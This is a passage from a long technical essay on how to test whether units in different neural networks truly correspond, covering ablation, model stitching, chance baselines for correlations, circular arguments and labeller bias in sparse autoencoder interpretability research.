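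O'Neill and colleagues also found ten pairs whose descriptions had little in common, despite cosines above 0.95 and an average activation similarity of 0.91. In one pair, one description was about substructure in dark matter and galaxies, and the other was about subgraphs. Perhaps both latents detect something more general, such as parts of a larger structure, and each description is too narrow because the labelling model saw abstracts from only one field. If so, two descriptions can differ even when the latents detect the same thing.

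Both dictionaries come from the same embedding model, so these pairs are not matches between independently trained networks. The closest evidence on such matches comes from SharedSAE, which transferred descriptions between four language models, and from the study in which volunteers compared latents across vision models. In both cases, however, joint training helped create the matches.

### Similar triggers and different effects

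A description of when a unit fires leaves out what the unit does. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared both when units fire and what they do in two one-layer transformers trained from different random seeds, each with its own autoencoder. They paired each latent in one model with the latent in the other whose activations were most similar. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons paired the same way.

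To compare effects, they calculated how much each latent directly raises or lowers the model's score for every token in the vocabulary, then correlated these lists for each pair. The effects matched much less closely than the activations. Two latents for Arabic script had an activation correlation of 0.91 but an effect correlation of 0.23. Another two latents both fire on an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects were negatively correlated.

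Much of this disagreement concerned tokens that hardly matter. Both journal latents strongly promote the full stop that comes next in these citations, and their effects on other tokens look like noise. Such noise can hide agreement. If two latents each raise the score of one shared token by 50 and change the scores of 50,000 others by independent random amounts with a standard deviation of 1, their effects across the whole vocabulary have a correlation of only about 0.05, although both strongly promote the same token.

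Bricken and colleagues therefore tried a measure that gives more weight to relevant tokens. At each position $t$ in a text, they multiplied the latent's activation by its effect on the token that actually came next:

$$a_i(t)\,v_i(\text{next token})$$

They correlated these products across the two models and found that pairs with similar activations usually had similar products. This tests both members of each pair, in separately trained networks. It would also detect two latents with identical activations and opposite effects, because their products would have a correlation of −1. However, it covers only direct effects on the output. These are nearly all of a latent's effects in a one-layer model, but in a deeper model later layers can transform or cancel an effect.

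### Removing matched units

Ablation measures indirect effects as well as direct ones. Nandan and colleagues zeroed the universal neurons in each of their five GPT-2 models, which changed the models' predictions much more than zeroing the other neurons did. The effect was largest in the first layer. But they zeroed all of a model's universal neurons at once and did not compare one neuron's effect with its partner's. The result is evidence that universal neurons are important as a group, but it does not show that matched neurons have the same function.

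The comparison is also hard to interpret. Nandan and colleagues report that zeroing all the non-universal neurons, which make up about 95% of the feed-forward neurons, hardly changed the predictions. They do not describe a control group of the same size as the universal group.

Latents with the same trigger can also differ in how much they affect the model's output. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied latents that fire on a single token, which makes their triggers easy to compare. Deleting one lowered the model's score for its token in 178 of 208 conditions, each a different combination of layer, model and dictionary. But the effects varied more between families of autoencoders than between model sizes within a family. With the LlamaScope family, the token returned to within twice its original rank 96% to 98% of the time,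 so something else in the network apparently compensated. The study compared groups of latents rather than matched pairs.

Some latents match a feature's direction without having any effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) matched latents with 22 known features and then removed the latents. In the better of two autoencoders, two of the 22 latents had cosines above 0.9999 with their features but never fired when those features appeared on their own, so removing them changed nothing. The same thing happened to 17 of the 22 in a deliberately degraded autoencoder.

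Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared the effects of both members of a pair. Li trained five autoencoders on one layer of an image encoder and matched their latents one-to-one by direction. For each pair, Li removed one latent, then separately removed its partner, and recorded the changes in the encoder's output, $\delta$ and $\delta'$. The error is

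$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2}$$

where the sums run over a set of new images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is no more than half the size of $\delta$. Across three combinations of encoder, layer and dictionary size, between 12% and 70% of pairs passed. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches, or when the second autoencoder had random directions.

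Matching directions are not enough to pass. Li also made copies of the autoencoders that kept every direction but exchanged the encoder weights among the latents. Matched latents then had a cosine of 1 but fired on different parts of the images, and none of the pairs passed. One can calculate the same error at the layer where the latents act, before any later layers run:

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two lists of activations, and $r$ is the ratio of the lists' overall sizes. If the sizes are equal, a pair needs $c\rho \ge 0.875$ to pass. Two latents with $c = \rho = 0.9$, which most studies would count as a good match, have an error of 0.38 and fail. This simpler calculation mispredicted the full test's result for at most 1.3% of pairs in any setting.

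Li's pairs come from two dictionaries of one network, so both output changes are in the same space and Li could subtract one from the other. Two separately trained image encoders have different output spaces. Language models are easier to compare because their outputs are token probabilities. SharedSAE relied on this when it tested output effects and found little overlap between models.

Effects can also change with context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual latents from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all tokens changed. Few latents had a consistent effect. Latents for facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects that varied within a few directions. Latents for operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, mostly had effects with no simple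 pattern, as one would expect if the word to copy is different each time.

Two networks might each have a latent that helps with copying, with both latents raising the score of "enlarged" in one prompt and of "berry" in another. Averaged over many prompts, neither latent would have a clear effect on any word, so comparing their average effects could miss the match. Comparing their effects prompt by prompt would find it. Hoang and colleagues studied only one model, so they did not test matched pairs.

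### Stitching two networks together

Another kind of causal test passes one network's activations to another. In model stitching, a researcher runs network A up to some layer, converts its activations with a trained map, and feeds the result into the later layers of network B. If the combined network performs well, B's later layers can use the information in A's converted activations.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, stitched together language models of different sizes from the same family, using a linear map plus a constant. Stitching the early layers of GPT2-small to the later layers of GPT2-medium gave a prediction loss of 3.08, about the same as GPT2-small's own loss of 3.07 but worse than GPT2-medium's 2.77. Stitching Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B gave a loss of 3.28, worse than either original model's (2.52 and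 2.36).

According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), a layer of A can replace a layer of B if it contains all the task information in B's layer and the map is powerful enough to extract it. The two layers can divide this information among their units differently, so good performance doesn't mean that their units match.

Stitching can connect units that detect different things. Suppose A labels an image "wolf" when its wolf unit fires, and B does so when its snow unit fires. Mapping the wolf unit to the snow unit produces a stitched network that labels every wolf correctly, even on the balanced test set, where B alone is right only half the time. This high accuracy hides the difference between the units, which a researcher would notice only by comparing the stitched network's answers with B's.

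*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) cites a real example in which researchers successfully stitched networks trained to solve the same task with different visual cues. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) warns that a map trained for accuracy on the task can give network B activations very unlike its usual ones and still lead to correct answers.

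Chen and colleagues instead fit the map to B's own activations, which helps only if the inputs are varied enough. The wolf unit predicts 81% of the variance in the snow unit on the original 10,000 images, but none on the balanced set.

Chen and colleagues also used their maps to transfer individual latents. They converted B's activations into A's space, applied A's autoencoder, and converted the result back. This gives every latent of A a counterpart in B, but the map creates the counterpart, so its existence is not evidence that B had such a unit. The counterpart's behavior in B is better evidence.

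Chen and colleagues compared behaviour using the same product of activation and effect as Bricken and colleagues. Between the two GPT-2 models, latents for sentence structure, such as one for the last comma in a list, mostly transferred well. Latents for subject matter, such as food or animals, tended to transfer either well or badly. One latent in GPT2-small helps to switch off an attention head, a part of the network that moves information between tokens. Its counterpart in GPT2-medium does the same but also helps to activate attention, which Chen and colleagues could not explain.

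### Triggers, effects and relations

Which of these tests is relevant depends on what gives a unit its meaning. That could be what triggers the unit, what the unit causes the network to do, or how the unit relates to other units, much as the meaning of "Tuesday" depends on its place in the week. Philosophers have defended similar positions about the content of thoughts, known respectively as informational, consumer-based and conceptual-role theories.

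One of the latents that Bricken and colleagues studied fires most strongly on the word "the" in mathematical text and raises the probability of words such as "denominator". One could describe it by its trigger, as detecting "the" in mathematics, or by its effect, as predicting a mathematical noun phrase. The description by effect also explains why the latent fires on adjectives such as "special", which, like "the", often come before nouns.

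If triggers determine meaning, researchers should run both units on inputs that separate the likely alternatives, and check for missed cases as well as false alarms. If effects determine meaning, they have to remove or activate each unit in its own network and compare the results in many contexts. The two views can give the same unit different meanings. B's snow unit detects snow perfectly, but activating it makes B answer "wolf", just as activating A's wolf unit does in A, so on the second view it is a wolf unit that makes mistakes.

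If relations determine meaning, researchers have to compare how each unit relates to the others in its network. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) recommends measures of this kind, because a model can give the same readouts as a brain while organising its neurons into different groups. Lan and colleagues test relations more simply, by comparing distances between latents. But relations alone may not determine which units match. In the two-neuron rotation example, the features $f_1$ and $f_2$ are perpendicular, and swapping them changes no relation between them. Researchers would have to match some units by their triggers or effects before relations could help match the rest.

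The best test may also vary between latents. Hoang and colleagues cite Arad and colleagues (2025), who distinguish latents that mainly capture patterns in the input from latents that have an understandable effect on the output. Comparing what triggers latents suits those that recognise a word, but it could miss a match between two latents that promote the same word in different contexts.

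## Chance matches and circular arguments

Tests of meaning start from a matched pair, but a search for the best match always returns a pair, even if network B has no real counterpart for the unit in network A. A researcher therefore needs to know how high the best match's correlation would be by chance.

### The largest of many correlations

The measured correlation between two unrelated units is rarely exactly zero. On $n$ independent inputs, it varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt n$, so with 1,000 inputs most chance correlations lie between −0.06 and 0.06. A search over $M$ candidates keeps only the largest. Its typical value is

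$$r_{\max} \approx \tanh\!\left(\frac{z_M}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

where $z_M$ is the expected maximum of $M$ draws from a standard bell curve (4.39 for 100,000 draws). The function tanh corrects for the fact that a correlation can't exceed 1. The formula gives these chance maximums:

| Independent inputs | 1,000 candidates | 100,000 candidates | 10 million candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
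| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The number of inputs matters much more than the number of candidates. With 100,000 candidates and 10 million independent tokens, the maximum expected by chance would be only 0.001. But studies that use millions of tokens can have far fewer effectively independent inputs, especially for units that rarely fire.

### Rarely active units

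In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data in which some features were active on 6% of inputs and others on 3 in a million. They chose this range to imitate the long tail of rare features in real models.

A very rare latent fires about three times in a million tokens. Suppose the other network has 100,000 unrelated latents that also fire three times each, at random. Each has about a 9 in a million chance of firing on any of the same tokens as the first, so there is a 59% chance that at least one does. If all the firings are equally strong, a pair that shares one token has a correlation of 0.33. For ordinary units, the highest correlation expected by chance would be this large only if the researcher had used about 160 inputs instead of a million.

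Uneven firing strengths make the problem worse. Suppose each latent fires once with strength 10 and twice with strength 1. If the strong firings of two latents coincide, their correlation is about 0.98, whatever happens on the other tokens. With 100,000 candidates, a given latent has at least one such match by chance about 10% of the time.

Latents with more typical firing rates are much less likely to match closely by chance. The unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues studied in GPT-2 fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, or 1,800 times in a million. If latents fire randomly at this rate and with equal strength, the chance maximum is below 0.01.

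Firings also come in clusters. If a latent fires 300 times in one long document and nowhere else, every firing coincides with anything peculiar to that document, such as its subject or formatting. Researchers can guard against this by excluding units that fire in too few separate documents.

### What each baseline rules out

The formula assumes independent inputs and well-behaved activations, so researchers usually estimate the chance level by repeating the search on altered data. Each alteration rules out a different explanation:

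| Baseline | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled inputs | The size of the search, given how often and how strongly units fire | Slow changes that coincide by accident |
| Circular shifts | The size of the search and accidental slow changes | Any common response to the inputs, however simple |
| Rotated axes | Information that two layers share along any axes | Coincidences between rarely active neurons |
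| Untrained networks | Architecture and inputs without training | Which part of the training produced the match |
| Frequency-matched permutations | Agreement between any units that fire about equally often | Pairs that are only roughly right |

Shuffling the inputs of one network makes them look more independent than they are. Suppose two networks process a film in 10,000 segments, and each unit keeps the same value throughout a scene of 100 segments. Only 100 inputs are then independent, and the largest of 100,000 chance correlations is about 0.42. Shuffling breaks up the scenes and lowers this estimate to 0.04, so a researcher could mistake an accidental 0.42 for a strong match. A circular shift instead keeps nearly all the scenes intact, because it moves one network's whole series along in time and wraps the end around to the beginning.

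A baseline of rotated axes underestimates chance correlations between rare units. A rotated coordinate mixes many neurons, so it has some activity on almost every token. For a unit that fires three times in a million tokens, the best of 100,000 rotated coordinates would have a chance correlation of only about 0.004, while the best of 100,000 equally rare units would have one of 0.33. Subtracting the rotated baseline would therefore not remove the chance match. Such matches are unlikely to explain many of Gurnee and colleagues' universal neurons, because the study used 100 million tokens and averaged over four other models.

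The untrained networks in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* had few matching neurons, so architecture and inputs alone don't explain the matches between the study's trained networks. But training gives networks several things in common, and this baseline doesn't show which of them produced the matches.

Frequency-matched permutations swap partners only among units that fire about equally often. If the original pairs came from a search, the researcher has to repeat the search after each permutation. Otherwise, the test compares the best pairs with random ones, and even pairs found by searching noise would pass.

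### A shift test on three multimodal models

*The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* shows that a match can easily beat chance and still be hard to interpret. The study trained a separate autoencoder on each of three models that process video, sound and text: Qwen3-Omni, Ming-flash-omni-2.0 and MiniCPM-o 4.5. From each autoencoder, it selected 184 to 190 features whose activity followed brain responses in people watching *Friends*. One-to-one matching between the selected sets gave average absolute correlations of 0.51 to 0.53.

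For the baseline, the study shifted one model's series by every amount from 5% to 95% of its length and found the best matching again each time. The highest average among the 12,044 shifts was about 0.04 for each pair of models. The study reports this as a probability of 1 in 12,045, which is too precise because neighbouring shifts give similar results. The exact probability hardly matters, though, because 0.04 is so far below 0.51. Searching through many possible matchings can't explain the result, because the study repeated that search after every shift.

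The selection of features might raise the correlations between them, because the study chose both sets for following the same brain responses. If two features each have a correlation of $c$ with one brain response and are otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other is $c^2$. At $c = 0.3$, this gives 0.09, more than twice the shift maximum. Reaching 0.52 would require $c = 0.72$, which is unlikely for a single feature, since the study's predictions from each model's combined activations averaged only 0.34 to 0.38 across brain regions.

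The selection could have a larger indirect effect if brain responses mostly follow a few broad properties of the programme, such as whether anyone is speaking. Both sets would then contain many features that follow speech, and almost any pairing of those features would give a high correlation. The shifts don't test for this, because they misalign the speech in the two series.

The study also matched random sets of features that it had not selected, and their correlations averaged about 0.04. Random sets would score low even if every feature in Qwen3-Omni had a perfect partner in Ming's dictionary. That dictionary has 16,384 features, so a random set of 184 would contain the partners of only about two of 185 random Qwen features. The low average therefore does not show that features related to the brain are unusually well shared.

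A better test would be to re-pair the selected features at random across the two models. If these random pairs correlated at 0.45, that would mean both models follow the same few properties of the programme. If they correlated at 0.10, that would be good evidence that individual features have counterparts in the other model.

### Judging pairs on the data that selected them

A circular argument assumes part of what it is meant to prove. Matching can involve one when a researcher uses the same data to choose pairs and to judge them. For example, the researcher might select the unit in network B that correlates most with a unit in network A, then cite their high correlation as evidence that the two units correspond. With enough candidates and few enough inputs, that correlation would be high even if no unit in B were related to the one in A.

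Suppose a unit in A has a counterpart in B with a true correlation of 0.30, and a search uses 100 independent inputs to compare A's unit with this counterpart and 100,000 unrelated candidates. The best unrelated candidate typically reaches 0.42, so the search will usually choose it over the real counterpart. On new inputs, the unrelated candidate's correlation with A's unit would average zero.

To keep selection from inflating the correlation, researchers can choose pairs on one set of documents and measure their correlation on another, much as de Varda and colleagues did with held-out sentences. Splitting by token isn't enough, because tokens from the same document would end up on both sides. Researchers can also repeat the whole search on shifted data, so that selection raises the baseline as much as the real result.

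Neither remedy helps if the whole collection is misleading, as with the wolves in snow.

Researchers can also reuse the selection data without measuring another correlation. If a search pairs two units because their activations rise and fall together, the units will tend to share their most activating examples. Finding that these examples resemble each other therefore adds little evidence for the match.

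### Does matching select selective neurons?

*Neuron Populations* found that matched neurons respond more selectively than unmatched ones. Some of this difference comes from matching neurons by correlation. In the paper's capacity model, two neurons correlate more strongly the more cleanly each carries their shared feature, so this method favours neurons dominated by one feature. We should therefore expect matched neurons to be more selective even if training doesn't tend to make shared features cleaner.

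Matched neurons become more selective as models grow, but selection could produce this trend too, because a smaller fraction of neurons is matched in larger models. Suppose selectivity follows the same bell curve in small and large models, and matching picks the most selective neurons. The top 5% of a bell curve average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 1% average 2.67. If the matched fraction fell from 5% to 1%, matched neurons would be more selective on average in the larger model, even though the overall distribution was the same.

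But selection from an unchanging distribution can't explain the whole result, because the study found that unmatched neurons became less selective as models grew, both in its vision models and in Pythia. Under that explanation, their average selectivity would have risen slightly, from 0.11 standard deviations below the mean to 0.03 below, because fewer of the selective neurons would have been matched and so left out of the group.

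Researchers could measure how much it explains by comparing the same fraction of neurons at every size, such as the 1% with the highest correlations. They could also measure selectivity on data not used in the matching, as the study did for its one JavaScript neuron.

### Recurrence and interpretability

Another circular argument begins with the claim that a unit which recurs in several networks must be a real feature, not an accident of one training run. The researcher justifies treating recurrence as evidence by saying that the recurring units are interpretable. Interpretable descriptions can be illusory, and if the researcher defends them by pointing out that the units recur, neither claim has independent support.

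Both could have a common cause, such as frequency. A latent that fires on a common word is easy to describe, and it is easy for any autoencoder to find because the word appears so often. Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. Three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, a top-k autoencoder, recovered 43%. The features they found were almost exclusively the most frequent ones. Dictionaries with this bias would agree on frequent features whether or not those features matter most to the network.

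Researchers have to measure recurrence and interpretability separately to avoid a circular argument. Gerasimov and colleagues did this by defining stability from directions alone. They found that descriptions of stable latents predicted firing better than descriptions of unstable ones. GPT-5 could also tell whether a latent was stable from its description alone, with 88% accuracy. Recurrence and interpretability are therefore related in that model, though the stable latents also fired more often.

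A stricter comparison would use recurring and non-recurring latents that fire equally often and on the same number of different tokens. If the recurring latents still had better descriptions, frequency and simplicity could not explain the difference. Researchers would then need a criterion that involves neither recurrence nor description, such as how much removing a latent changes the network's predictions.

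### Interpretable latents from untrained networks

Interpretability is weak evidence for a match, partly because networks that have learned nothing can also have interpretable latents. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained top-k autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights.

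A language model described 100 latents sampled from each autoencoder, based on text that activated them. It then received new examples with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the latent fired on those tokens. In the largest model tested, the scores for trained and random weights were very similar.

In a control, the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so a repeated word had no consistent representation. Scores fell to near chance. Latents therefore seem to need consistent inputs to be describable. They don't need a trained network, because a random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, and an autoencoder can pick that word out.

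Latents from random networks were also simpler, usually firing on one token or a few in both early and late layers. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. The standard score did not reflect this difference.

Other experiments did find a gap between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues' descriptions of latents scored clearly better for a trained one-layer transformer than for a random one. Heap and colleagues found lower scores for small models such as Pythia-70m when the weights were random. They also cite 2024 work in which Karvonen and colleagues extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is unusual because many concepts coincide with rare words. A useful chess concept, such as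 a knight fork, may not be rare.

Lan and colleagues responded by comparing directions. They trained autoencoders on Pythia-70m and on a randomised copy, and found that the two dictionaries were only slightly similar, less so than two dictionaries that both came from the trained model. Comparing how directions are arranged can detect a difference that description scores miss. However, the more similar pair came from the same network, so the result doesn't show that two different trained networks would be as similar. Lan and colleagues note that the small similarity between the trained and randomised models fits Heap and colleagues' finding, since simple latents for single tokens can appear in both.

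Suppose two untrained networks give every word its own random vector. If an autoencoder on each network finds a latent for "Wednesday", the two latents fire on exactly the same tokens and have a correlation close to 1. The networks' neurons might not match at all, because each neuron would mix many words arbitrarily. The scarcity of matching neurons in untrained networks therefore does not mean that their latents would fail to match, so researchers who match latents need a baseline measured on the latents of untrained networks.

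Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. Using trained Gemma and Llama models, they fixed either the latents' directions or their encoder weights at random values, or let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. These restricted autoencoders scored nearly as well as ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts with latents (0.69 against 0.72).

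The partly fixed directions were less random than they may sound, because training could still change them considerably. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which still allowed a cosine of up to 0.6 with some unrelated feature. A random direction in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma's, would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 with that feature.

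The experiment strengthens the warning about autoencoders with the same random start. Suppose two of them start with the same direction, and training changes it in unrelated ways until each version has a cosine of 0.8 with the original. The two versions will have a cosine of about 0.64 with each other, so they would appear to match even if the autoencoders had learned nothing in common.

### One labeller for both networks

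Descriptions can also agree because the same language model wrote them. If the model gives the same label to a latent in A and its match in B, concluding that the latents share a meaning assumes that the labels are accurate and that the model would have detected a difference.

A labeller may make the same mistake in both networks. If the strongest examples for a wolf unit in one network and a snow unit in the other show wolves in snow, the labeller might call both units "wolves". The labels would then match because the labeller tends to name animals rather than backgrounds.

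A labeller that often uses the same broad labels will also agree with itself by chance. If it calls 80% of latents "a specific word", 10% "punctuation" and 10% "a topic", random pairs will have the same label 66% of the time:

$$0.8^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.66$$

An observed agreement of 75% therefore covers only about a quarter of the distance from chance to perfect agreement.

Instructions can bias the labels further. For its illustrations, *Neuron Populations* gave a language model examples with the activations of neurons from several models, told it that the neuron was "shared across multiple language models", and asked for one summary. This is a reasonable way to illustrate a match, but the resulting label isn't evidence for the match, because the prompt didn't allow for differences between the neurons. The study did not use these labels to count matches or measure selectivity.

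In a fair test, different labellers would describe the two units, each using different texts and without being told that the units had been matched. The researcher could then swap the descriptions, as O'Neill and colleagues did, and compare the results with those for unmatched units that fire equally often. If both labellers are language models, they may still label units in similar ways because their training data is similar, so people should check some of the labels.

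### Rival causes of a genuine match

Even if a match passes all these tests, the two networks might still have learned the same unit because they had the same training data, architecture or objective, or because the world contains a regularity that any capable network would learn. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to train networks that differ in one respect at a time and compare their match rate with that of networks that differ only in random seed.

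| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Train on collections with no items or sources in common | Matches disappear |
| Architecture | Use a different design with the same data and objective | Matches disappear |
| Objective | Set a different task with the same data and architecture | Matches disappear |
| Structure in the world | Change all three, keeping the subject matter | Matches remain |

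Wang and colleagues compared Pythia with Mamba, which has a different architecture but was trained on the same text with the same objective. The change in architecture lowered the average correlation by only 0.02, which suggests that most of the agreement does not require the same architecture. The comparison doesn't show whether the agreement comes from the text, the objective or the world.

*Neuron Populations* found matches between vision models with very different objectives, including generating images, filling in hidden parts of them and pairing them with captions. So some matches don't require a shared objective. But the models also differed in other ways, so these comparisons don't show how many more matches a shared objective would add. The study's explanation of the matches assumes that the models learn from comparable data.

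A small drop in matching after one factor is changed also doesn't prove that the factor is unimportant, because another shared factor may be enough to produce the match. If sharing either the training text or the objective is enough for two networks to develop a unit for the days of the week, changing only one of these factors would leave the match in place. Researchers would have to change both to see an effect.

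Shared data and structure in the world are the hardest causes to tell apart, since a network learns about the world only through data. Even datasets made by different people can be similar because of how they were made. Photographers tend to center their subjects, and separate collections of web text contain many of the same pages.

Researchers can test whether a match reflects the world or only the training data by adding a regularity that the world doesn't have. They could put a small blue square in every photograph of a boat in two collections that otherwise share nothing, and train one network on each. If both networks developed a unit that responds to boats and blue squares alike, that match would come from the data. The researchers could then remove the squares from one collection and retrain its network. On new photographs without squares, the match should persist if it reflects boats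 themselves and disappear if it depends on the squares.
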